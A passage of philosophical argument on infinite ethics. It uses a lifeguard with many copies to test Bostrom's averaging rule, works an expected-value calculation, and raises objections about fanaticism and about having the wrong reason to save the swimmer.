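Suppose that one region in a trillion contains a copy of the lifeguard with a swimmer to save, and that each rescue adds 40 units of value. The expected share of rescues is 82 per cent if she swims and 18 per cent if she doesn't. Swimming therefore raises the expected value per region by 0.64 × 40 divided by a trillion, or about 26 trillionths of a unit. This is tiny but above zero, so she has a reason to save him.

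The rule also makes fanaticism less of a problem. Without it, the most likely way to affect infinite value may be through some remote technology or a god. The rule gives saving a swimmer infinite stakes too, and one lifeguard's choice is linked much more strongly to another's than to any of those remote possibilities. But this works only if all infinite values are of the same order. If some are infinitely larger than others, a remote chance of a larger one again outweighs every rescue. Bostrom suggests ignoring the larger ones, but this is another exception with no independent support.

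A more basic objection is that the rule gives the lifeguard the wrong reason to save the swimmer in front of her. His life contributes nothing to the average. On the evidential version, he matters only because saving him is a sign that others will live. If she already knew what share of her copies would swim, rescuing him would not raise the expected average, and she would have no reason to do it. Bostrom notes that causal decision theorists could instead adopt the rule as a moral principle, much as people accept that one should follow rules that would be good for everyone to follow. She would then have a reason to swim even if she knew the share. But the sum of differences already gives her a reason to save him for his own sake, without relying on her copies.
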